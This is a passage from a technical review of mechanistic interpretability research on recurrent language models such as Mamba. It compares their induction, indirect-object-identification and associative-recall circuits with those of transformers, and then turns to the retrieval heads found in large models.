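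The most visible difference is that Mamba, with help from its convolution, does both steps in one layer, while an ordinary transformer needs two. This has little to do with recurrence, because attention can also do induction in one layer if it gets similar help. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) proves that a single attention head can do so once its keys and values mix in those of the previous token. The smeared-key experiment by Olsson and colleagues also suggested that one layer can be enough. The number of layers is therefore poor evidence that the two architectures use different algorithms. Mamba's fixed-size state is a more important difference because stored pairs must share limited space, but this affects how well the lookup works, not what the steps are.

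### No replication yet in larger Mamba models or RWKV

No one appears to have published a replication of the full circuit in a larger pretrained Mamba model or in any version of RWKV. The work on Mamba-370m provides evidence for the off-by-one write, but on a different task.

For RWKV, the only evidence is the earlier argument from its design, that token shift makes induction possible within a single layer. *Eagle and Finch* (2024), the paper on RWKV versions 5 and 6, makes the same argument. It is not known whether trained RWKV models do induction this way. The answer would also help explain off-by-one writing. Token shift reaches back only one token, so at B+1 it can supply B but not A. An RWKV layer that forms the pair by itself would have to write it at B rather than one token later.

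The closest later experiments are on hybrid models. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied models including Qwen3.5-4B, which mixes Gated DeltaNet layers with attention. There, recurrent layers carry information about A to B's position, and the next attention layer matches the second A against it. When they disrupted this transfer in Qwen3.5-4B, B's lead over a competing answer fell by 1.44 logits. Restoring only the attention key at B's position recovered 98% of the loss.

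That experiment separates the key from the stored content, which Wang and colleagues didn't do in Mamba. It also shows that a recurrent layer can link A and B without the one-token delay. But attention does the retrieval in these models, and it can only match A against a position that carries information about A, so the result doesn't show where a purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet model would write the pair.

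## Indirect object identification in Mamba-370m

Induction only requires a model to look up what followed a word earlier in the text. Indirect object identification (IOI) also requires it to work out which names occur twice and rule them out, so there are more steps to compare with a transformer. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso traced part of this process in Mamba-370m, which has 48 layers, numbered 0 to 47. They chose it because it is the smallest Mamba model that does the task well, with about 96% accuracy on their prompts.

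### Three names and five corruptions

The best-known IOI prompts contain two names and repeat one. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the two-name version so easy that its results were misleading, so their prompts contain three names and repeat two of them. An example would be "Friends Anna, Paul and Mark went to the school. Anna and Paul gave a book to", where the answer is "Mark". Their four templates begin with "Then", "Afterwards", "When" or "Friends" and are otherwise nearly the same. Every name is a single token.

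Patching the model required a second prompt with a different answer. They changed one name at a time, in five ways. In the table, each letter stands for a name, the comma separates the two clauses, and the arrow points to the answer.

| Name changed | Original prompt | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First | C A B, A B → C | D A B, A B → D |
| Second | A C B, A B → C | A D B, A B → D |
| Third | A B C, A B → C | A B D, A B → D |
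| Fourth | A B C, A C → B | A B C, B C → A |
| Fifth | A B C, A B → C | A B C, A C → B |

Changing one of the first three names changes the answer, but A and B still occur twice. Changing the fourth or fifth name leaves the first clause unchanged but alters which names occur twice. A component that responds only to repetition should therefore be visible with the last two corruptions and almost invisible with the first three. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso report each corruption separately because each affects different positions.

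Their main measure is the normalised logit difference introduced earlier, with one change to handle prompts that the model gets wrong. They divide by the absolute value of LD_clean − LD_corrupted, where LD is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer. If LD is −1 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, a patch that lowers LD to −3 would score 2 without the absolute value, and a search for the highest score would tend to select connections that make the model more wrong. With the absolute value, the same patch scores −2.

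### Layer 39 as a bottleneck

They first patched the input of each layer at each token position, one at a time, and averaged the results over 80 prompts. This required the names to be in the same positions, so they used only three of the four templates. The normalised logit difference changed most when they patched layers 0 and 39.

Next, they removed each layer by setting its output to zero. This experiment has no corrupted answer to compare with, so they measured the right name's share of the total probability given to the four names in the original and corrupted prompts. That share is 83% in the intact model, and guessing would give 25%. Layers 0 and 39 were again essential, while most other layers mattered much less. The researchers could remove about half of the layers with little effect by repeatedly taking out the one whose loss hurt accuracy least. GPT-2 small was similarly robust.

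Unlike these two experiments, the blocking search described earlier separates moving information between tokens from processing a token in place. It looks for a small set of layers that have to move information, and it was run for each combination of corruption and template. Layer 39 was always unblocked first and had a large effect. Layer 15 was also in every set, but layer 0 was missing from 82% of them.

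Ensign and Garriga-Alonso take the absence of layer 0 as strong evidence that it usually processes tokens in place. But the blocking intervention also corrupts a layer's input about the current token, except at the output gate. If the model still does well, either layer 0's gate carries the information that matters, or later layers can compensate by reading the original token vectors from the residual stream. The measures also differ, since a patch can greatly reduce the logit difference without changing which name ranks first.

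Other sets may work equally well, which weakens the case for the rest of each set but not for layer 39, which all three experiments support. Jiang and Zhang (2026) found an example of this in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, which studied how Mamba models react to boundary tokens such as line breaks, where the selection gate opens unusually wide. In Mamba-2, they found two nearly disjoint sets of heads, and removing the second had at least as much effect as removing the first.

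### How the names enter layer 39

To see when layer 39 stores the names, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso compared what each token adds to the recurrent state with the state at other positions. A high cosine similarity suggests that the state has kept that token's contribution. The contributions that stood out came one token after each name, which is the off-by-one writing described in the previous section. In the example, the layer would add "Mark" to the state at "went".

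This comparison is only correlational and doesn't show whether layer 39 or an earlier layer does the shifting. To find out, the researchers patched each term of layer 39's convolution separately. At the position after the name, the term for the previous token had the large effect, so layer 39's convolution does the shifting, at least for most of the information that matters.

Patching the whole state at one position at a time made a difference from one token after the changed name to the last token of the prompt. Layer 39 therefore holds the names in its state until the model has to produce an answer.

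### Swapping one name for another

If layer 39 stores names at these positions, changing the stored name should change the answer. To test this, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso recorded the input to layer 39's state update, x, at the token after each name in a large set of prompts. They then averaged these vectors for every combination of name and position, with 50 to 100 values per average. Call the average for "Mark" as the third name μ(Mark, 3). To turn "Mark" into "Emma" without changing the text, they tried two edits:

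Replace: x′ = μ(Emma, 3)

Subtract and add: x′ = x − μ(Mark, 3) + μ(Emma, 3)

An edit counted as successful if the logit of the new answer exceeded that of the old one. Replacing worked adequately, while subtracting and adding succeeded more than 95% of the time. Subtracting and adding probably works better because it preserves the other information in x, such as information about the verb or the rest of the sentence.

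This is stronger evidence than the patches, because the researchers built the edit from averages over other prompts. It implies that a name contributes roughly the same vector to x regardless of the sentence. It also makes it unlikely that layer 39 relies much on the name's own position, where the text still contained the old name.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso conclude that layer 39 represents names linearly in its state, but their experiment tests the input to the state. The layer writes the product of x_t, Δ_t and a projection of x_t, and Δ_t also depends on x_t. Even with Δ_t fixed, doubling x_t would quadruple the result. Adding a name vector to the input therefore doesn't add a fixed vector to the state, although its effect on the answer is still very predictable.

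They also took averages from one position and used them at another. Vectors for the first three names were interchangeable, so an average for "Emma" as the first name also worked at the position of the third. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso offer two explanations. The circuit may not record which of the three positions a name came from, or it may record this and have some way to correct a wrong position. They didn't test which is right.

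For the fourth and fifth names, they wrote in the original answer. In the example, changing the fifth name from "Paul" to "Mark" makes "Paul" the right answer, because "Paul" now occurs only once. Vectors from the first three positions fitted much less well for these two positions. So by the time names reach layer 39's state, the model represents those in the second clause differently from those in the first.

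This difference could equally mean that a name is repeated or that it is in the second clause. The prompts can't separate the two because every name in the second clause is a repeated name. A prompt that introduces a new name in the second clause would separate them.

Layer 39's convolution probably doesn't create the mark. In this model it reaches back only two tokens, which Ensign and Garriga-Alonso suspect is due to a bug in Mamba's training code. At the token after the fifth name, it doesn't reach the full stop between the clauses, so they infer that an earlier layer must have moved the relevant information. Their argument leaves out the current token, which is "went" after the third name and "gave" after the fifth, so the convolution could in principle distinguish the two positions. But the first three names are interchangeable even though different tokens follow them (a comma, "and"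 and "went"), which suggests that the next word matters little.

A simple mechanism would fit these results, though no one has tested it. Suppose a name's first mention adds a vector u to what the last token will read from the state, and its second mention subtracts the same vector. The last token then reads

u_Anna + u_Paul + u_Mark − u_Anna − u_Paul = u_Mark

The two mentions of the repeated name cancel, so the model needs no separate step at the end to suppress it. Vectors from the first clause would not work in the second because they would have the wrong sign. The cancellation would also require the state to keep both mentions at similar strength despite the decay between them. One could test this by checking whether the averaged vectors for first and second mentions of the same name have opposite effects on the final readout.

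### From layer 39 to the answer

Layer 39 adds a vector to the residual stream at every position, but patching these outputs changed the answer only when done at the last token. This is consistent with the layer collecting names as they appear and outputting the result at the last token, where the model predicts the answer.

Positional edge attribution patching gives similar results. With a target of at least 85% accuracy, the circuit still contained some edges from layer 39 at positions other than the last. Removing them all reduced accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%, and the normalised logit difference from 0.877 to 0.873. The researchers say these edges may be mostly spurious, or a backup mechanism may replace them.

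They also ran the search without positions and pruned the resulting graph further with ACDC, an older method that patches each edge in turn and drops it if the score hardly changes. For this step, they split each layer into its convolution terms, state input and output gate. The final circuit had 88% accuracy on new prompts and an average normalised logit difference of 0.84. Accuracy rose above the 85% target because the threshold was so low that ACDC mostly removed edges that hurt performance. They also found from this search that layer 39's convolution moves names one position forward.

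The circuit with positions is far from a neat diagram. Nearly every layer before 39 sends something to layer 39 at all five names. Layer 0 also sends the names to most layers up to 40, but to none from 41 onwards. Three features of the graph are more informative:

- Layers 28, 29, 30, 33, 35, 37 and 38 have edges into layer 39 at the last token, where they could influence what it reads from its state.
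- At the second and fourth names, layer 34 has no edge to layer 39, but it has one at the following word. Its own convolution may therefore also move names forward.
- At the last token, layer 39 sends its output to layers 43, 45, 46 and 47, as well as directly to the final output.

An edge in this graph means only that a gradient estimate predicts that patching it would matter. The graph doesn't show what information the edge carries, which Ensign and Garriga-Alonso call the main drawback of automatic methods.

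Kevin Wang and colleagues found a GPT-2 circuit that retains 87% of the full model's logit difference, but this figure isn't comparable to the 0.84 for Mamba. The GPT-2 study removed everything outside the circuit by averaging over prompts with three unrelated names, whereas the Mamba study changed one name and kept everything common to both prompts. A circuit can also score high and still be incomplete. In GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 logits, which is most of the full model's logit difference. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't report such a test for Mamba.

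### Role by role against GPT-2 small

| Role | GPT-2 small | Mamba-370m |
|---|---|---|
| Move a name to the next position | Previous-token heads | Layer 39's convolution |
| Detect a repeated name | Duplicate-token and induction heads | Not identified |
| Suppress the repeated name | S-inhibition heads | Not identified |
| Bring the answer to the last token | Name-mover heads | Readout of layer 39's state |
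| Turn it into a prediction | Name-mover heads write it directly | Not identified (after layer 39) |

Layer 39 is a good candidate for the role that name movers play in GPT-2. Both deliver the answer at the last token, at a similar relative depth. Layer 39 is the 40th of 48 layers, and the three main name movers are in the 10th and 11th of GPT-2's 12. Both also seem to work for names in general. When Kevin Wang and colleagues passed the vector for a name through a name mover, that name was among the five most likely tokens more than 95% of the time. The name-swapping experiment is a rough counterpart in Mamba, although it tests the layer's input and the model's final answer, with eight more layers in between.

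The role of those eight layers is still unknown. The direct edge from layer 39 to the output suggests that layer 39 may write part of the answer itself, as name movers do, but layers 43 to 47 may have to decode the rest. Applying a logit lens to layer 39's output alone would be an easy first check.

The resemblance in the first row of the table is superficial. GPT-2 uses previous-token heads only in its second way of detecting duplicates, whereas Mamba uses the shift to get every name into its state.

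Layer 15 looks like a candidate for duplicate detection because every minimal set contained it, but it must also do something with the name that occurs once. With the first three corruptions, A and B occur twice in both prompts, so a blocked layer 15 would still detect them correctly, yet layer 15 was still necessary in the search. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso single it out for future work.

The seven edges into layer 39 at the last token mean that suppression could come from an earlier layer changing C_t there, which would be the closest equivalent to S-inhibition. But the special vectors for the fourth and fifth names slightly favour the other possibility, that the model marks names as repeated when it writes them. Patching only C_t at the last token, with the fourth or fifth name changed, would help to decide between them.

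GPT-2 and Mamba may also differ in what they use to pick out the repeated name. GPT-2's S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about where that name first appeared. The position signal is stronger. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, cites a regression in which position has a weight of 2.31 and the name itself 0.99. The heads that detect duplicates supply mainly the position signal. Patching their outputs to change that signal had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while patching them to change the name but not its position had less than 8%.

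In Mamba, however, the vectors for the first three names are interchangeable, so layer 39 may not use their positions. This would make sense for a recurrent layer, because its state has no separate slot for each position. Knowing a name's position would be of little use unless the layer had stored names by order. An attention head can use a token's position to ignore it, because every earlier token is still available to attend to. If this is right, both models exclude repeated names but identify them differently.

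Mamba may not have a separate part for each of the missing roles. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports that a one-layer transformer with just two heads can solve a symbolic version of the task perfectly, so even a transformer can solve that version without GPT-2's full set of roles.

A model's outputs alone can also indicate whether it relies on spotting repeated names. Kevin Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeats the right answer, as in "John and Mary went to the store. Mary had a good day", before the part where John gives something away. Both names then occur more than once, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso didn't try such prompts on Mamba. The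 same errors there would suggest that Mamba also relies on spotting repeated names, but wouldn't show how it does so.

### A partial replication and no later circuits

The IOI experiment on Mamba-130m by Junxuan Wang and colleagues is a partial replication, and it showed the same off-by-one writing. They used prompts with two names and replaced both names throughout, so "Brandon and Mark … Mark" would become another pair with the second name repeated. They then patched the state input at each layer and position, while blocking effects that pass through other layers' states.

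This design could reveal little of the circuit beyond the late writing. The second name is the repeated one in both prompts, so a signal that marks it by position would be the same in both runs. Blocking the other states also hides any process in which one layer detects a repetition and a later layer stores the result. The paper gives no accuracy for Mamba-130m on the task and doesn't look for duplicate detection or suppression.

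No later study appears to have traced a circuit in a recurrent model for IOI or for either of the two tasks that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso suggested trying next. Those tasks are "greater than", in which a model completes a span of years with a later year, and predicting the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The July 2026 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* still uses their 2024 study as its example of IOI in Mamba.

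More recent research on IOI has studied transformers. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) searches for circuits in GPT-2 small, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. It uses attention heads as its units, so applying it to Mamba would require different units. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) covers IOI and "greater than" and tests gradient estimates in five transformer families. For IOI, it predicts large errors in Pythia-410M and small ones in GPT-2, so the accuracy of such estimates can't be assumed in Mamba either.

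The approach in *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) would be easier to transfer to Mamba. This method flips the answer in six transformers by changing a small subspace of the residual stream at the repeated name and the last token. Mamba also has a residual stream, so the same experiment could show whether information about the repeated name is in a similar place, even if we don't know which layer put it there.

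## Associative recall in small models trained from scratch

A pretrained model can show which mechanism it uses, but not easily which part of the architecture the mechanism depends on. To find that out, researchers train small models on one artificial task, remove a component, and train again. The usual task is associative recall. The model reads pairs of keys and values, then sees one of the keys again and has to give its value:

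A 2 C 3 F 9 C → 3

The pairs are random in every text, so the model has to take the answer from the context. This is induction, with "C 3" as the pair to repeat. In a harder version, multi-query recall, the model has to recall several values in the same text.

### What a fixed-size state rules out

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, use a counting argument to prove a limit for a related task, copying a whole string.

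1. The model reads a string of L symbols and then a marker that tells it to start copying. From here on, its output depends only on its state, so each state leads to exactly one output string.
2. A state of b bits can take 2^b different values. The model can therefore produce at most 2^b different strings.
3. With an alphabet of D symbols, there are D^L possible strings, all equally likely.
4. The model is therefore right on at most 2^b / D^L of them.

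For 300 random letters, the number of possible strings, D^L, is 26^300, or about 2^1,410. A model whose state is ten bits short of the roughly 1,410 needed will copy fewer than one string in a thousand correctly, however well it is trained. A transformer avoids this limit because its stored keys and values grow with the text. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that finds the earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and copies the token that followed, as an induction head does after matching a single token.

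A recurrent model's fixed-size state limits how much it can recall, but models usually operate far below that limit. Jelassi and colleagues note that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits can hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A recall task with 32 pairs of symbols from a vocabulary of 8,192 requires storing at most 832 bits, or 26 such numbers, while one layer of a tiny Mamba with a width of 16 has 512 numbers in its state at the usual settings. Yet when Jelassi and colleagues trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy up to 300 letters, transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent models. Capacity alone can't explain a gap at that length.

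### Finding where the key's information goes

Arora and colleagues compared seven architectures on recall with 32 pairs and 8,192 symbols. Besides attention, Mamba and DeltaNet, they trained H3 (an older state-space model), Hyena and BaseConv (which use long convolutions), and Based (which combines convolutions with linear attention). The models had two layers and widths from 16 to 256, and they tuned the learning rate for each. Attention reached 100% accuracy, Based 98.9%, Mamba 90.3% and DeltaNet about 85%, while H3 and Hyena did far worse.

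To see how the models got their answers, Arora and colleagues replaced the key in the context, so that "C 3" became "K 3" while the query was still C. They then restored the second layer's input at one position to its value from the original run and measured how much of the lost probability of "3" came back. The position where restoring the input recovers the probability shows what the first layer has already done.

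| Position restored | What it means if the answer returns |
|---|---|
| Value ("3") | The first layer has added information about C to the position of "3", and the second layer uses it to find "3" |
| Query (the last C) | The first layer has already brought the answer to the end |
| Key (the first C) | The first layer hasn't moved the information, and the second layer does the whole job |

In nearly all the attention models, restoring the value position recovered the full probability, as expected if they use the two-head induction circuit. Based gave the same result. In the best Mamba, Hyena and H3 models, restoring the query position recovered almost all of the probability. Arora and colleagues called this direct retrieval, because a single layer seemed to find the answer at the end without an intermediate step.

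Results from one-layer models support the claim that Mamba needs only one layer for associative recall. Mamba reached 96.25% with one layer and 91.25% with two, while a one-layer attention model failed. When Arora and colleagues gave Mamba three layers, it usually still did the task in the first layer and never in the middle one.

However, the test detects only what passes from one layer to the next. Mamba-130m forms and retrieves its pairs within one layer, as described earlier, so the test would also classify a circuit like that as direct retrieval. The first layer of Based contains only a convolution and the second contains the linear attention, so any pairing by the convolution has to cross between layers, where the test can detect it. Mamba has both components in the same layer. The split between induction and direct retrieval therefore partly reflects how the designers arranged the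 components.

### A discovery about Mamba, or a new definition of induction?

In the May 2025 version of their paper, Arora and colleagues concluded that Mamba solved recall without induction. They reversed this in a January 2026 revision, after looking inside the first layer. They trained Mamba models with convolutions of different widths, and the models failed unless the convolution covered at least two tokens. In the models that succeeded, the first layer's convolution moved information about the key to the position of the next key.

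In "A 2 C 3 F 9", information about C thus arrives at F. A convolution of the usual width of four, applied at F, also covers "3", so the layer can write both halves of the pair into its state together. The pretrained Mamba models show the same off-by-one writing. Arora and colleagues define induction as association followed by retrieval, and they now say that Mamba performs induction because it does both.

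The revision is partly a relabelling. The first version required the association to be stored at the value, which Mamba still doesn't do, and the new definition no longer specifies where it has to be stored. But the new experiments also show that Mamba pairs the symbols before the query arrives, which the earlier ones had left open, and that the convolution is responsible.

The broader definition is better for comparing architectures because it doesn't depend on where a layer ends, but it also makes the label less informative. Nearly any recurrent model that succeeds at recall has to associate C with "3" before C returns, so saying that Mamba "does induction" adds little to saying that it does the task well. It is more useful to know that Mamba's convolution forms the pair and its recurrent state stores it.

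### Recall when the pair isn't adjacent

In ordinary text, a word and the word it belongs with can be several tokens apart. The answer to "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by" is "John", and it would still be "John" if the text began "John had decided to have some chicken". Arora and colleagues designed a second task, associative treecall, to capture this. A random grammar generates a string with a tree structure, in which the last symbol produced by each rule is the parent of the others. The model is then given one symbol from the string and must output its parent.

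If one rule produces "a b c P", for instance, the parent P comes three tokens after a but only one after c. The distance varies more when longer strings separate a symbol from its parent. A short convolution with fixed weights handles this poorly because it always looks back by the same number of tokens.

Mamba nevertheless did best, matching or beating every other architecture at every width in the revised paper's main setting. More surprisingly, it still reached 93.4% at width 256 after Arora and colleagues removed its convolutions, slightly above Based (92.2%) and BaseConv (89.7%), which kept theirs. In the Mamba models without convolutions, restoring the value position brought back most of the answer, so the first layer's recurrence carried information about the symbol to its parent, and the second layer retrieved the parent from there. This mechanism meets even the first version's stricter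 standard for induction.

Mamba can therefore learn a division of labour close to the transformer's, but an easier solution is normally available. Arora and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Aviv Bick and colleagues found an induction-like mechanism in large Mamba models trained on ordinary text, a finding that appears to conflict with the results on plain recall.

It isn't clear that the tree structure makes the difference, though. The tree task used 20 symbols and plain recall used 8,192, so carrying the right symbol through the recurrent state may have been easier in the tree task. The grammar also makes some answers more likely than others, and the models still gave the right answer a fair amount of probability when the key was corrupted. In a separate test, Arora and colleagues left a fifth of the possible query–answer combinations out of the training data. Attention scored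 95.6% on combinations it had seen and 68.1% on the held-out ones, and accuracy dropped substantially for all the architectures. Some of the high accuracy on this task comes from learning the grammar. The restoration results are less affected, because they measure only what the model loses when the key changes.

### Is the problem capacity or training?

Mamba may be able to exceed the 90% it scored on plain recall. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, trained more than 3,000 models on multi-query recall and copying. Attention succeeded over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba's accuracy was near zero at most of them and near perfect in a narrow window, which an earlier comparison could have missed because it used a coarser grid of learning rates. With finer tuning, Mamba solved recall on 512-token texts with 64 pairs at model widths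 far below 512.

DeltaNet was about as insensitive to the learning rate as attention. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that Mamba's decay makes the training signal from distant tokens vanish, while DeltaNet can keep old content without letting it fade. They didn't test this explanation separately.

They found a similar pattern on the copying task of Jelassi and colleagues, where the shape of the model also mattered:

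| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

If all the Mamba models used the same number of state values per channel, the 24-layer model had about 45% more total recurrent state than the wide model that succeeded, so it didn't fail for lack of total state. Either each layer needs a certain width, or the deeper model is harder to train. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) also points to training, because it found that Mamba learned both copying and recall considerably better when its layers started from weights that made it easier for them to imitate attention.

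Okpekpe and Orvieto also looked for signs of induction in the training curves. In one-layer attention, they saw a sudden bump in the loss, like the one that accompanies induction heads in deeper transformers, but no gain in accuracy. They suggest that induction heads began to form but were of no use without a second layer. One-layer Mamba also showed a bump and then solved the task, while Hyena learned smoothly. A bump in the loss can have many causes, so without interventions on these models it is only weak evidence of which mechanism was forming.

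Okpekpe and Orvieto's one-layer transformers recalled one pair per text on average, whatever the length. They take this as a hint that the memory is too small, but a simpler explanation is that the models store which values occurred but not which key each belongs to, and so pick among those values at random. With 64 queries and 64 values, each pick has a 1 in 64 chance of being right, which gives one correct answer on average. The same average holds for any other number of pairs. Adding a convolution to the attention layer's keys raised accuracy from 2% to 99%, while adding it only to the queries had no effect, as one would expect if the missing step is linking each value to its key.

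They found that one-layer Mamba still scored 98% after they removed the convolution, which conflicts with the work by Arora and colleagues. They conclude that the convolution isn't essential and that Mamba's ability comes from the recurrent part.

### The recurrent state as a hash table

That 98% is hard to explain from the layer's equations. The implicit attention weight of "3" at the final C is C_i (A_i … A_(j+1)) B_j, where j is the position of "3" and i the position of the query. Without a convolution, B_j depends only on "3" and the decay factors depend only on later tokens, so the weight would be the same if the key before "3" were K instead of C. The one other way to link C to "3" is through the gate at "3", which can alter what the layer stored at C just before. But the gate also alters what the layer stored at all the older keys, so it seems a poor way to keep dozens of pairs apart.

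Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, got the result that the equations suggest. They started with a one-layer Mamba that recalled 16 pairs perfectly, then removed one component after another and retrained it. Accuracy stayed at 100% after they removed the decay, the output gate and the nonlinearity after the convolution, and shortened the convolution to two tokens. When they also removed the convolution, accuracy fell to 6%, or 1 in 16, which again matches guessing among the values.

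This supports Arora and colleagues but isn't quite conclusive, because the final model was also missing its other components. Okpekpe and Orvieto count two successive blocks as one layer, and their description doesn't make clear whether their Mamba version had a second block that could mix tokens. If it did, the model could have done induction in two steps without a convolution.

What remains after these removals is simple enough to write down. Let e_t be the vector for the token at position t, and let F be a matrix that compresses it to N numbers. The convolution makes both e_t and e_(t−1) available, and the layer computes

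h_t = h_(t−1) + e_t (F e_(t−1))ᵀ, y_t = h_t (F e_t)

The layer stores each token in the state under a key made from the token before it. In "A 2 C 3 F 9 C", it stores "2" under A, C under "2", and "3" under C. When C returns, the layer reads with the key for C and gets "3". It also stores useless pairs, such as C under "2", but these have different keys. The pair "C 3" enters the state at "3", because a two-token convolution at F no longer reaches C. Recall therefore doesn't require the off-by-one writing seen in the wider models.

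This would work perfectly with a separate dimension for every symbol, but the state would need V² entries for a vocabulary of V symbols. A practical model compresses the keys into N dimensions and the values into D. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so many can share the space with little interference. Koren and colleagues compare the result to a hash table, a data structure that maps a large set of possible keys to a small number of slots, with occasional collisions.

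They checked that trained models do this, using a purely linear version of Mamba. Individual weight matrices are hard to interpret because many combinations have the same effect, so they multiplied together all the matrices along each path through the layer. The products showed that, as predicted, the readout compared the current token only with the token before each stored value, and the output contained only the stored values. The state looked random, but projecting it back into the vocabulary revealed the pairs from the text.

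Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, proved that a one-layer Mamba with a two-token convolution can solve multi-query recall for any input. They also constructed a wider solution that has no input-dependent gates in the recurrence and uses the output gate to pick out the answer. The standard recall tasks therefore don't require selection, the input-dependent gating of the recurrence that is Mamba's main innovation.

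That is partly because each key in them has only one value. If C occurs first with "3" and later with "7", the layer has to discard the older pair. Mamba's gate is badly suited to this because it has a separate setting for each channel, while in this scheme each key occupies its own combination of state coordinates. Huang and colleagues tried a variant whose gate has a separate setting for each coordinate. It did at least as well as Mamba at every size on a task where the model has to output the token that followed the key's latest occurrence. The delta rule addresses the same problem by replacing the value the state returns for one key.

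### How recall grows with state size, layers and heads

The interference between stored pairs behaves like random noise, so Koren and colleagues could estimate how often it hides the right answer. For N_f pairs and one query, the probability of success is approximately

p ≈ Φ( √(ND / (N_f + N)) − √(2 ln V) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term measures how far the right value stands out from the noise. The second is the threshold it has to clear, which rises slowly with the vocabulary because there are more wrong answers that might score highly by chance.

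With 16 pairs and 1,024 symbols, the threshold is 3.7. For N = D = 16, the first term is 2.8 and the model should succeed about 19% of the time. It should succeed about 81% of the time for N = D = 32, and almost always for N = D = 64. Accuracy therefore rises steeply over a fairly small range of sizes, so two models on either side of that range can look qualitatively different even if they use the same mechanism.

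The memory needed grows in proportion to N_f log V. Koren and colleagues use a more general form of the counting argument to prove that any model with a fixed-size state needs at least that much, up to a constant factor. Mamba's method therefore uses close to the least memory that a recurrent model can use. Linear models trained on recall followed the formula well. Full Mamba models followed a curve of the same shape, but only after the researchers fitted one of its constants to the data.

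More layers help in the simplified model because their state sizes add up. A one-layer model with N = 12, a two-layer model with N = 6 and a four-layer model with N = 3 all got about 38% on the same multi-query task. Koren and colleagues report the best of several training runs, so these results reflect capacity rather than ease of training. The copying results above suggest that deep and wide models are not equally easy to train.

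Multiple heads help recall less than one might expect from transformers. In Mamba-2, all heads use the same B_t and C_t, so they store different parts of the value under the same key. Koren and colleagues prove that the simplified model therefore has the same recall as a single head of the same total width. Giving each head its own B_t and C_t increases the effective state size and improves recall, but requires more parameters. Recall gets worse if the heads share the stored content instead.

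The same study tested pretrained Mamba-2 models on lists of random eight-letter keys paired with five-digit values. Accuracy fell as the lists grew, and the largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, recalled the most pairs. Among the three smaller models, the larger ones didn't consistently recall more, so the formula can't yet predict how much a language model will recall.

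## Retrieval in large Mamba models: the heads that do it and the gates that miss

Pretrained Mamba models fall behind transformers mainly on tasks that require looking something up in the prompt. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained Mamba, Mamba-2 and a transformer, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. The recurrent models matched the transformer on common-sense and science benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about 57 subjects on which guessing gives 25%, Mamba-2 scored 29% and the transformer 46%.

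Much of that gap came from the format. An MMLU prompt lists four answers under the letters A to D, and the model has to produce a letter. When Waleffe and colleagues left the options out and scored the text of each answer, Mamba and the transformer both got 39%. The recurrent models apparently had the knowledge but had trouble matching the right answer to its letter. More training helped, and after 3.5 trillion tokens Mamba-2 was only about one point behind on the standard format.

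It didn't help with phone books, where the model reads a list of names and numbers and then has to give one person's number. The transformer was almost always right on lists that fitted its training length of 4,096 tokens. The recurrent models began to fail at about 500 tokens, often giving a wrong number with several correct digits.

### Gather heads and aggregate heads

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, trace these difficulties to a small number of heads. They use "head" for any unit with its own pattern of mixing tokens, whether an attention head, a Mamba-2 head or a single channel of the original Mamba.

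A multiple-choice question might ask about the central node of a wireless network, with each option on its own line and "B. Access Point" as the right one. A gather head condenses a segment of text into the segment's last token. At the line break after "Access Point", it attends to the tokens of that line, so the vector at the line break holds both the letter and the answer. An aggregate head in a later layer acts at the end of the prompt, after "Answer:". It attends to the four line breaks, gives most weight to the one whose summary fits the question, and passes on what the model needs to output "B".

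The same two steps, gather and aggregate, also work for a dictionary with lines such as "scallops:84". They resemble the association and retrieval steps of induction, except that the gather step can join many tokens and the aggregate step can select by meaning.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, had already found such heads, called "correct letter" heads, in the 70-billion-parameter transformer Chinchilla. They called their explanation partial because it didn't fully account for the heads' behaviour when the answer labels were random. Bick and colleagues extend the idea to retrieval in general and to recurrent models.

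### Pruning Llama-3.1-8B to one head per step

To isolate the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer with 32 layers of 32 heads, Bick and colleagues cut the model down in three stages.

1. They removed layers from the end, one after another. Scores on knowledge benchmarks declined steadily, while MMLU stayed about level and then dropped sharply. They kept everything up to the layer whose removal caused the drop, which left 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17.
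2. In this shorter model, they removed each layer in turn and put it back. Removing layer 16 or 17 badly hurt MMLU but hardly affected the knowledge benchmarks.
3. They zeroed the heads in these two layers individually to find the critical ones, then removed all the others. This left head 22 in layer 16, the gather head, and head 24 in layer 17, the aggregate head.

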